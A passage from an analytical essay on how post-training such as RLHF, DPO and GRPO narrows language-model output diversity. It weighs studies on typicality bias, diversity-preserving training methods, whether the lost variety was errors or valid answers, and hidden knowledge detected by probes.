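short of a stronger penalty or different rewards. In the other situation, all correct answers earn the same reward, as they do when a program marks solutions right or wrong. Here the optimum removes wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. If the starting model used one proof 99% of the time, so will the optimal model, but training has not made the correct answers any less varied than they were.

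The paper's simplest experiment produced more narrowing than this. It trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, and the rest settled on 2. Under the formula, a run could settle on 1 only if the starting model already gave 1 nearly every time, and no run could settle on 2, so the optimum cannot explain these results alone.

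Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this concentration to the path training takes. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. In their simplified model, training raises an answer's raw score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and wrong answers have the other 20%. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the first gains at a rate of 0.10 and the second at 0.06. The first gains faster because it started with a higher probability, and its growing share then makes it gain faster still.

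The theorem from Sinha and colleagues describes training without a KL penalty, so they go too far in calling collapse inevitable. Adding a penalty changes where training ends up. When correct answers have equal rewards, the advantage also shrinks toward zero as wrong answers disappear, which slows the drift. Still, a weak penalty might take longer to restore the original balance than a real training run lasts, which would explain the models that could only output 1.

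GX-Chen and colleagues found much less narrowing in a more realistic test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with a reward model and counted the functionally distinct answers it gave to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a similar algorithm called RLOO, with standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The objective can specify an extremely narrow target, but the model may remain far from it if training stops early.

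### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The analysis so far has taken the rewards as given, but in RLHF they come from raters who disagree. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived how this disagreement affects the optimal policy.

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 13.9, and e^13.9 is about a million, so a model that started with both answers equally likely would give A 99.9999% of the time. In general, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

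This table applies their formula to three majorities, with both answers equally likely at the start:

| Raters who prefer A | How often B appears at β = 0.1 | How often B appears at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | Once in 3 answers | Once in 3,000 |
| 60% | Once in 59 | Once in 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 80% | Once in a million | Once in 10⁶⁰ |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way would almost always choose the same one of two synonyms, even when people hardly care which it uses. The table supports this at β = 0.01 but not at 0.1, where a near-even split stays fairly even. Their geometry example holds at both settings. If 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, the optimal model will almost always try a classical construction, even on problems that only coordinates can solve.

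Real models are less extreme. DPO preserved well over half of the original variety in both Olmo 3 lines, which would be impossible if training had reached the optimum on questions where raters clearly disagreed. Some amplification is also useful. Raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this is probably random error. If four out of five raters pick the correct answer and the fifth misreads the question, a model that reproduced their split would be wrong a fifth of the time.

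### Typicality bias

The formula preserves variety among equally good answers only if they receive equal rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they generally do not, because raters prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge easily processed statements to be truer. The paper calls the resulting preference typicality bias, and measures how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model.

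They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer received the higher helpfulness rating. It did more often than chance. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of receiving the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47, depending on the base model. In their formula, the reward is an answer's true usefulness plus α times its log probability, and they estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

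*Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader test of five base models on four preference datasets, in which the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of bias, because better answers may also be more probable. The pattern also appeared in the dataset where GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so replacing human raters with an AI judge would not necessarily remove it. Skobelev and colleagues add that collecting more preferences does not help, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce their bias.

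The effect on the optimum is easy to derive. Replace R(y) in the reward formula with R_true(y) + α log p₀(y). Since e^((α/β) log p₀) is the same as p₀ to the power α/β, the optimum is proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(R_true(y)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so training raises their starting probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature, but for whole answers rather than for each token.

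Suppose a model recommends four equally good sea novels with shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and α is three times β, so that the power is 4:

| Novel | Share before | Share after | Copies in a million samples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moby-Dick* | 50% | 87.9% | 879,000 |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 30% | 11.4% | 114,000 |
| *Lord Jim* | 15% | 0.7% | 7,100 |
| *The Sea-Wolf* | 5% | 0.009% | 88 |

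The effective number of recommendations falls from 3.1 to 1.5. The order of the books does not change, and this can happen even if raters don't think *Moby-Dick* is any better than the others. *The Sea-Wolf* drops from 50,000 appearances in a million samples to 88, so a developer who collected only a thousand answers would probably miss it.

It is hard to tell from the estimates of α whether a power of 4 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, but their formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the totals differ by 100 times as much as the averages, so an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, this gives a power of 1.06, while putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7. To get a power of 4, β would have to be about 0.002 for answers of 100 tokens, or about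 0.02 for answers of ten.

The experiment matched answers on correctness, but a more typical answer may still be clearer or better organised than an equally correct one, and a rater who rewards clarity is not biased. The experiment is good evidence that raters reward typical text, but it does not show how much of that reward is undeserved or how much the reward narrows a model's outputs.

### Training methods that keep more variety

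A developer can replace the narrow target with a broader one. Slocum and colleagues do this by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One part rewards entropy, the spread of the model's answers, and the other rewards answers that are likely under the starting model. Ordinary training gives both parts the same weight, β, but their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight. When that weight is 1 and the starting model gives two answers equal probability, an 80–20 split among raters produces an 80–20 split in the outputs.

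In practice, they found that intermediate weights worked best, because quality fell as the weight approached 1. One of their examples sets β to 0.1 and the entropy weight to 0.2. With those values, the formula still gives an 80% majority 99.9% of the answers, so the method reduces the majority's dominance but remains far from proportional representation.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at higher sampling temperatures, on all nine combinations of three quality and three diversity measures. On the hardest school mathematics problems, where one correct solution in 128 attempts counted as success, it beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. But standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models did worse when they had only one attempt, so Soft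 Preference Learning would be a worse choice for a developer who wants one reliable answer per prompt.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, MARA, adds a bonus to answers above a quality threshold that the starting model rarely gives. The bonus is just large enough to make all the answers above the threshold equally likely in the target distribution. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, the better version of MARA raised the number of distinct answers from 3.88 with RLOO to 4.62, and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. Its score on the training reward model was slightly lower, at 15.33 compared with 15.56. Embedding diversity stayed at about 0.19, so diversity improved on only one of the two measures.

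Lanchantin and colleagues' DivPO keeps the DPO formula but changes the pairs of answers used in it. Standard DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO samples a pool of answers, scores them, and uses the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred example and the most ordinary of the bad ones as the rejected example. One version measures how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, which works directly against typicality bias.

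When asked to invent 10,000 people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of them Astrid. On average, 24% of the names, places and jobs were unique. The share was 9% after DPO with fresh samples drawn during training, and 54% after DivPO under the same conditions, with almost no change in the quality score. The training reward checked only the format of these answers, so it could not have penalised an invented city.

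The loss of quality was clearer in a task where the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality was 6.4% lower. When Llama expanded the lists into full stories, the stories contained 15% more unique words and scored about 2% lower. With a looser quality threshold, they contained 30% more unique words and scored 7% lower. Counting unique words is a poor way to measure how much plots differ, as the sixteen rewordings of *Moby-Dick* showed, so the results for names and cities are more convincing.

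Sinha and colleagues try to break the feedback loop with inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer and 4 give another, each copy of the common answer receives 1.33 and each copy of the rare one receives 4, so both answers get the same total reward. In theory, the model ends up giving each answer a probability proportional to its original reward.

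They tested this in a grid with four equally good destinations. Standard GRPO concentrated on one, while the scaled version found all four and reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a larger grid with sixteen destinations, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also report that the scaled version collapsed less on reasoning and molecule-design tasks and performed at least as well as the baseline.

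Making an answer's probability proportional to its reward has a drawback when mediocre answers outnumber good ones. If one answer has a reward of 1 and ten others each have a reward of 0.2, the good answer would appear only a third of the time. Under the ordinary formula with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, it would appear 99.7% of the time. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. Unless somebody grouped them by content, sixteen differently worded essays would each count as a separate answer, and the scaling would not change their relative rewards.

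None of these methods addresses the variety lost in SFT, the stage that reduced variety most in the Think line of Olmo 3. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on story writing. Variety increased with model size in the base versions but generally decreased with size in the instruction-trained ones. In the paper's own training runs, variety also fell as the model fitted its SFT examples more closely and as the number of examples grew. Larger models seem to lose more variety because they are better at copying a narrow set of examples.

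Their remedy separates the choice of what to write about from the writing itself. During pretraining, each document comes with a short annotation that lists features such as its topic and the people in it. The SFT examples also have annotations, but fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the response that follows. The model thus learns how to answer from the SFT data, while its choice of subject still reflects pretraining. Given a prompt, it first writes an annotation and then a response to match.

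Models trained this way lost up to six times less diversity than models trained with ordinary SFT. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. Springer and colleagues also report a better trade-off between diversity and quality than with ordinary SFT. The main burden is annotating the pretraining documents before training begins, so a developer cannot simply apply the method to an existing base model.

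## Does narrowing remove errors or valid answers?

Much of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, though the training methods above treat lost variety as worth recovering. If a model gives sixteen different answers to a sum, at least fifteen are wrong, and a later model is better off not learning from them.

The Olmo 3 base model makes many scattered mistakes of this kind. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that taking the most common of the model's sixteen answers to each GSM8K problem raises its accuracy from 56% to 80%, which can only happen if the wrong answers tend to differ from each other. The finished Think model makes far fewer mistakes and gains almost nothing from this method.

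Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* why base models write so much useless text. Pretraining minimises the forward KL divergence from human text, which does little to stop a model from also writing things that no person would. Training on human approval is closer to minimising the reverse divergence, which penalises such text more heavily. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that narrowing might be desirable for safety, at least in a system meant to predict what a person would say. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it only justifies removing text that no human would write. Minimising the reverse divergence also lets a model drop minority opinions that people do hold.

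### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training discards little of value, even on open-ended questions. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial yes/no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as who is the greatest woman in history. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the chat answers were also far longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37.

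To test whether the chat model left out anything useful, they drew five base-model answers for each chat answer to the open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered its information. Base answers with information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the chat answer usually covered the helpful ones. In the paper's example, one of the five base answers is a block of data in a computer format.

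On the controversial questions, GPT-4 also sorted answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both sides and did so consistently.

Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where a model's views vary from one answer to the next, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers several views. Suppose a base model recommends *Moby-Dick* in half its answers and *Lord Jim* in the other half, while a chat model recommends both every time. The chat model's answers don't vary, so most of the usual measures would record a collapse. Yet a student model trained on only one answer to this prompt would learn about both books from the chat model and only one from the base model.

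The limit is the length of the list. If every answer lists the same five novels, a million answers still contain only five.

The coverage test is also poorly suited to finding rare answers. The study used five samples at a temperature of 0.5, which will mostly contain the base model's most common answers. GPT-4, which judged helpfulness, may also share human raters' typicality bias and may have marked down some valid but unfamiliar points.

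A second experiment tested whether the base model could imitate the chat model if it had the right prompt. The prompt contained example questions with the chat model's answers, and the researchers compared the best of five imitations with a real chat answer. On the open-ended questions, the word overlap reached 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two chat answers. On the controversial questions, it reached 0.31, compared with 0.36 between two chat answers. These closest imitations needed a prompt that also included a summary of the chat model's own answer, and that summary supplied much of the content.

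Even so, the experiment is decent evidence that the base model can also write the chat model's answers. Only the coverage test addresses whether the base model's other answers are worthless.

### Variety among outputs that meet a standard

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count variety only among outputs that meet a minimum standard. They gave models 108 programming prompts that describe an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what the program does with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as different if they return different results for at least one input.

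Suppose, for example, that a base model writes sixteen programs, of which four run, and all four do different things. A preference-trained model also writes sixteen, of which fourteen run, but those fourteen do only seven different things. The preference-trained model has produced more distinct working programs, seven against four, but a larger share of the base model's working programs are distinct, four of four against seven of fourteen.

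Both patterns appeared in the actual results, which cover base, SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The preference-trained models often scored as less varied on measures that ignore quality. On measures that account for quality, they scored as more varied than the base and SFT models, both for programs and for stories written from 100 prompts. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-trained models were less varied. They scored higher overall because so many more of their programs ran.

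Which result matters depends on whether a developer can filter the outputs. A developer who trains a student on every output would get more distinct, usable material from the preference-trained model. One who can test the programs first could draw 56 from the base model in the example, keep the fourteen or so that run, and might well find more than seven distinct ones among them. Filtering is easy for programs but much harder for stories, where the study had to use a language model to judge both quality and similarity.

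### Variety among correct answers

The most direct test uses six of the Olmo 3 tasks, where a program can check each answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured the embedding distance among all sixteen answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If the distance falls nearly as much among the correct answers, removing errors cannot fully explain the narrowing.

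Suppose a base model writes sixteen solutions to a problem, eight of them correct. The average distance between solutions is 0.40 across all sixteen and 0.30 among the correct ones. After post-training, these averages fall to 0.10 and 0.09. The drop among correct solutions is 0.21, which is 70% of the overall drop of 0.30, so most of the narrowing remains when wrong answers are excluded. If the base model's correct solutions had already been similar, with an average distance of 0.12, the fall to 0.09 would be only 10% of the overall drop, and nearly all the lost variety would have involved wrong answers.

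The paper states the share for each type of task, and its appendix gives the average distances, which allow a second calculation for the finished Instruct and Think models:

| Task | What counts as correct | Share of loss that persists, as stated | Share calculated from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | The text obeys the constraints | 83% | 91% to 95% |
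| Mathematics (three tasks) | The final answer matches | 57% to 64% | 60% to 71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | The program passes its tests | 38% | 62% to 65% |
| HumanEval (programming) | The program passes its tests | Under 10% | About 10% (Instruct) |

The paper's MBPP figures conflict with its text, which seems to have swapped two shares. From the base model to Instruct, the distance among all answers falls from 0.291 to 0.069, and the distance among correct answers falls from 0.196 to 0.058. That means 62% of the loss remains when only correct answers are counted, and 38% does not. A separate measure of how much correct programs differ in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, also drops from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. Most of the variety lost on MBPP was therefore probably among working programs.

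The HumanEval figure is based on very little data. The base model's first attempt works 1.6% of the time, and with sixteen attempts per problem it solves about 23 of the 164 problems (14%). Since the model almost always fails, most of what narrowing could remove is errors.

IFEval's check, by contrast, is too lenient. A program can confirm that a reply meets a word limit but not that it makes sense, so a rambling base-model answer could count as correct. If training then removed that answer, the change would look like the loss of a valid answer.

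Mathematics is therefore the most trustworthy case. More than half the loss of diversity remains when only correct answers are counted, but the loss is small. The base model's correct GSM8K answers contain an effective 1.7 different solutions per problem, compared with 1.3 for Think. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording or layout, which also affect embeddings.

The study also shows that one model can be narrower than another without being more accurate. One of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solve about 49% of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions are about twice as far apart. Taking a majority vote improves the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

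### Questions where the common answer is wrong

For a student, losing a second way to solve a problem matters less than losing the only correct answer. The study's quality results show how often at least one of a model's sixteen answers was correct:

| Task | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Geometry | 50.3% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| IFEval | 74.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
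| HumanEval | 14.0% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 54.0% | 53.2% | 58.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5% | 19.6% | 19.3% |

On most of these tasks, sixteen samples from a finished model are more likely to include a correct answer than sixteen from the base model. The base model might catch up with more attempts. The study cites work by Yue and colleagues in which base models overtook models trained by reinforcement learning when both had many attempts.

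Results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, point in the opposite direction. After narrowing, roughly 75 fewer of its 817 questions have a correct answer anywhere in the samples. First-attempt accuracy also fell, from 10.0% in the base model to 8.6% in Think and 8.1% in Instruct. Quality control is a poor explanation for the narrowing here, because the models became slightly less accurate. However, some of the base model's extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, and a student model would see each of them alongside many wrong ones.

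Majority voting also lowers accuracy on this task, from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think. A vote returns a model's most common answer, so it helps only when that answer is right. If a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a single misconception the other 40%, a vote among sixteen samples is right about 79% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote is right about 21% of the time.

The paper concludes that narrowing amplifies an error when the most common answer is wrong. That is arithmetically true, but the voting result does not show that narrowing caused the problem here. Voting also reduced the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, and hardly changed Instruct's. The misconceptions were already the most common answers before post-training, which presumably made them harder to remove.

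### Questions with no single right answer

The same test can't be run on short stories or opinions, where the base model was most varied, because no program can mark them as correct. The nearest substitute is to judge their quality. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models, which kept the base model's variety, won only about half of their comparisons.

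The individual stories improved a great deal, but the sixteen stories for each prompt also became much more alike. Removing bad stories explains the improvement but not the similarity, because good stories written from the same prompt can have many different plots and tones. Some valid stories have very likely become rarer, although nobody has identified which ones.

Results on contested questions are harder to interpret. On PRISM, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished models' answers more than 90% of the time, and the contradiction score fell from 1.09 in the base model to 0.95 in Instruct. The work on Llama 2 suggests a harmless explanation, which is that if every answer sets out the main positions, the answers will resemble each other while still including them all.

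However, that work used yes/no questions, where "both" covers the two sides by definition. Suppose a base model expresses three reasonable positions in 60%, 35% and 5% of its answers. A post-trained model might present the first two in every answer and never mention the third. Each answer would look more balanced than one from the base model, but a million of them would omit a position that the base model would have expressed about 50,000 times. The yes/no test could not detect this loss, and neither could the embedding measures. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* acknowledges that its measures cannot identify which perspectives are missing.

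*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compares models' outputs with human-written source data instead of with a base model's outputs. It found that the outputs were narrower than the source data for both text and code, and that the narrowing was hard to correct and could suppress minority opinions. The comparison is limited because the researchers did not analyse the models' full training data and had to choose which attributes of a text to compare. They also warn that reproducing the full range of the source text would bring back harmful and toxic ideas, so some of that range would need to be filtered out.

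People also hold different opinions and associate concepts differently, mostly without being wrong. Santurkar and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues compared models with human populations on these measures. Citing their studies, Shypula and colleagues say that models may not reflect the diversity of a whole population, but that it is unclear how much this limits the range of useful answers a model can give. A model could represent a population poorly and still give a user many good ideas.

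### Which tasks lose valid answers

The claim that narrowing removes valid knowledge is weakest for questions with one checkable answer. A student is usually more likely to see that answer in a post-trained model's samples than in the same number of samples from a base model. The main exception is questions about which there is a popular misconception. When a problem has several correct solutions, post-training makes the less common ones rarer, but the measured loss is modest in mathematics and uncertain in programming.

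The claim that narrowing removes valid answers is most plausible for stories, advice and contested questions, where many answers are acceptable and errors account for less of the variety. These are also the areas with the least evidence. A convincing test would have people agree in advance on a list of valid answers, including unpopular ones, then count how many appear in each model's outputs.

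## What a model knows and what it says

Premise 2 assumes not only that the answers missing from a model's outputs are valid, but also that the model still knows them.

Suppose a user asks a model who wrote an obscure sea novel. The right name may be the model's default answer, which it gives nearly every time. It may be rare, appearing in a few samples out of a thousand. It may be hidden, appearing in none of the samples even though the model's internal states rank it above every wrong name. Or it may be absent, because nothing in the weights links the book to its author.

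Premise 2 concerns rare and hidden answers. Whether an answer counts as rare or hidden depends on how many samples someone draws, since every answer keeps some probability above zero. Hidden and absent answers are harder to tell apart because neither shows up in the samples, so researchers have to look inside the model.

### Ranking answers from outside and inside

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, the researchers gathered plausible answers and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. The knowledge score, K, is the share of pairs in which a scoring method gave the correct answer the higher number. Random numbers would give a K of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

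An external scoring method may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The study used three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. An internal method may also use the numbers that the network computes on the way to those probabilities. The study's internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a candidate answer is correct from the numbers in one layer after the model has processed the question and the answer. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe's K is reliably higher than that of every external method.

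One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
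| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, so K is 1, even though Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times out of four and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. K measures only whether the order is right, and the probe still gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct.

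The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which are all hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on separate questions.

The probe's K was higher than the best external K in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which is the gap between, for example, 0.7 for the probe and 0.5 for the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3, because Llama 3 was comparatively good at judging whether a proposed answer was true. So a model may fail to write an answer that it would confirm if someone else suggested it.

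### What a thousand wrong answers show

All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the model has hidden knowledge, because a model that had never read about a couple would also get the husband's name wrong in all 1,000 samples.

As evidence, the researchers added the reference answer to the list and checked where the probe ranked it. The probe ranked it first on the 9% of questions mentioned earlier, or on 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation. The study's totals imply an average of more than 200 different wrong names per question about a spouse, so a random ranking would seldom put the right name first.

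Combining the study's averages gives a rough split of the questions into the four cases:

| Case | What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The single answer built from the likeliest tokens was correct | 21% |
| Rare | A correct answer appeared among the 1,000 samples, but not by default | 23% |
| Hidden | No sample was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer first | 9% |
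| Absent, or too deep for this probe | No sample was correct, and the probe ranked a wrong answer first | 47% |

The "rare" row overstates what the models know. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, so the probe usually failed to identify the rare correct answers. Many of these answers were probably lucky guesses, a possibility the researchers also raise. The last row, however, may include some knowledge that a better probe would find.

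It is also unclear what the probe detects. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether one model's internal states could predict when a different model would answer correctly. On random samples of questions, the states of strong outside models predicted this about as well as the model's own. On factual questions, the model's own states did better, by about 5%, only where the models disagreed. A probe might therefore respond partly to general signs of plausibility, such as a name from the right country and period, rather than to a memory of the particular marriage. Such partial knowledge would be enough to rank a list but perhaps not to produce the name.

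The main weakness in the evidence for premise 2 is that *Inside-Out* tested no base models. The models it tested, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had all been through post-training. Their base versions might have shown the same 40% gap, so this evidence doesn't establish that approval optimisation caused it.

Model size may matter more than post-training. *LUMOS* (2026) compared rankings on a probe with rankings on answer accuracy, separating facts in a model's training data from facts outside it. The probe came out ahead only for facts in the training data, by 18 places at 7 billion parameters and 13 at 13 billion. On one set of academic facts, the lead reversed at 32 billion. The models in *Inside-Out* had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so its 40% may be too high for larger models.

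### Answers that appear rarely

Rare answers are easier to study because they can be found in the model's ordinary token probabilities. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the correct answer among a model's most likely tokens. In one example, a model gives Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of general facts, Llama 3 8B's top token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, and one of its top five matched 57.9%.

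Those figures are too high, because any token that shares three consecutive characters with the answer counts as a match, as "Olympic" would for "Olympia". With the top 100 tokens, Llama 3 8B scores 90.5% on the best-known subjects and 87.1% on the most obscure. A measure of real knowledge would probably differ more between the two groups, which suggests that a good part of the score comes from accidental matches.

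In another experiment, which does not depend on that measure, the researchers used a prompt that allowed the models to answer "unsure", then blocked the tokens for that reply. On well-known DBpedia subjects, the share of correct answers from Llama 3 70B rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, although most models gained much less. Some correct answers had been missing only because the models were more likely to reply "unsure".

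Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for rare outputs on a much larger scale. They crossed 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write requests for poems. Sixteen post-trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then wrote about 1.13 million poems in response.

The models' poems are repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Matthews and Hamilton used a pronouncing dictionary to find rhymes between the ends of lines no more than two lines apart. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 30.7% to 49.8% of all rhyme occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 11.9% in 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation.

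Yet each model also used between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyme pairs. Anyone who read only a few dozen of the poems could easily conclude that the models knew just a handful. In the four-way split, most of these pairs are rare rather than hidden or absent, and a developer who collected all 70,000 or so poems from one model would have them in the training set. A student might not learn a pair that appears only once or twice, however.

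The comparison with human poets probably exaggerates the difference. Matthews and Hamilton point out that the human collection is far smaller and covers a different mix of forms and topics. In a small collection, most rhyming pairs appear only once, which keeps the share of the top 1% of pairs low whoever wrote the poems. Cutting each model's output down to 1,442 poems would have made the comparison fairer.

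Rare outputs also include mistakes. The Qwen models used "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and an Olmo model produced "donsystem", apparently in place of "don't". The rhymes are more trustworthy because the dictionary confirms that both words exist and rhyme.

As with *Inside-Out*, the study tested no base models. The poems show that a post-trained model can know many rhymes while mostly using a few of them, but they do not show that post-training caused this. A base model might also favor a few rhymes, such as "light" with "night".

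### Recall before and after post-training

A few studies compare a base model with its post-trained version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked at where the two versions store facts. They gave a model the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded its internal states. Then they gave it the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced its internal states, one at a time, with the corresponding states from the true statement. If a replacement moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true", the fact must have passed through that point in the network.

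Repeating this at every layer and word produces a map of where the model handles its knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base and post-trained versions were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or more on seven sets of statements. A state from the base model nearly always worked when the researchers inserted it into the post-trained model. A state from the post-trained model often failed in the base model, so post-training had added new ways of representing facts without disabling the old ones. A probe trained to separate true from false statements in the base model also worked on the post-trained model, with accuracy within four percentage points of a probe trained on that model directly.

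These results make wholesale erasure of knowledge unlikely. But the models only had to judge whether simple statements were true, such as statements about which country a city is in. A model could do that and still have lost thousands of obscure facts, or be unable to recall a fact without being shown it.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) looked for losses question by question, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same average score. They counted the questions that a model got right before a training stage and wrong after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. The model guessed about 6.7% of the questions correctly beforehand and got 30% wrong afterwards, so guessing alone would turn about 2% of all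 questions from right to wrong.

A study of nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks found low to moderate forgetting after post-training from a base model. Forgetting was worse on questions about culture and general knowledge, while scores in mathematics and logic mostly improved. Larger models forgot less. According to the study, a lost answer may only have become harder to elicit. Because the questions were multiple choice, the test could also miss facts that a model can still recognise but no longer recall.

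Much larger losses can appear when the model has to supply the answer itself. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked for the areas of 100 places and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. They drew 8 to 12 samples per question and recorded how often the most common answer was correct and how often any answer was:

| Model | Most common answer correct, base | Most common answer correct, post-trained | Any answer correct, base | Any answer correct, post-trained |
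|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
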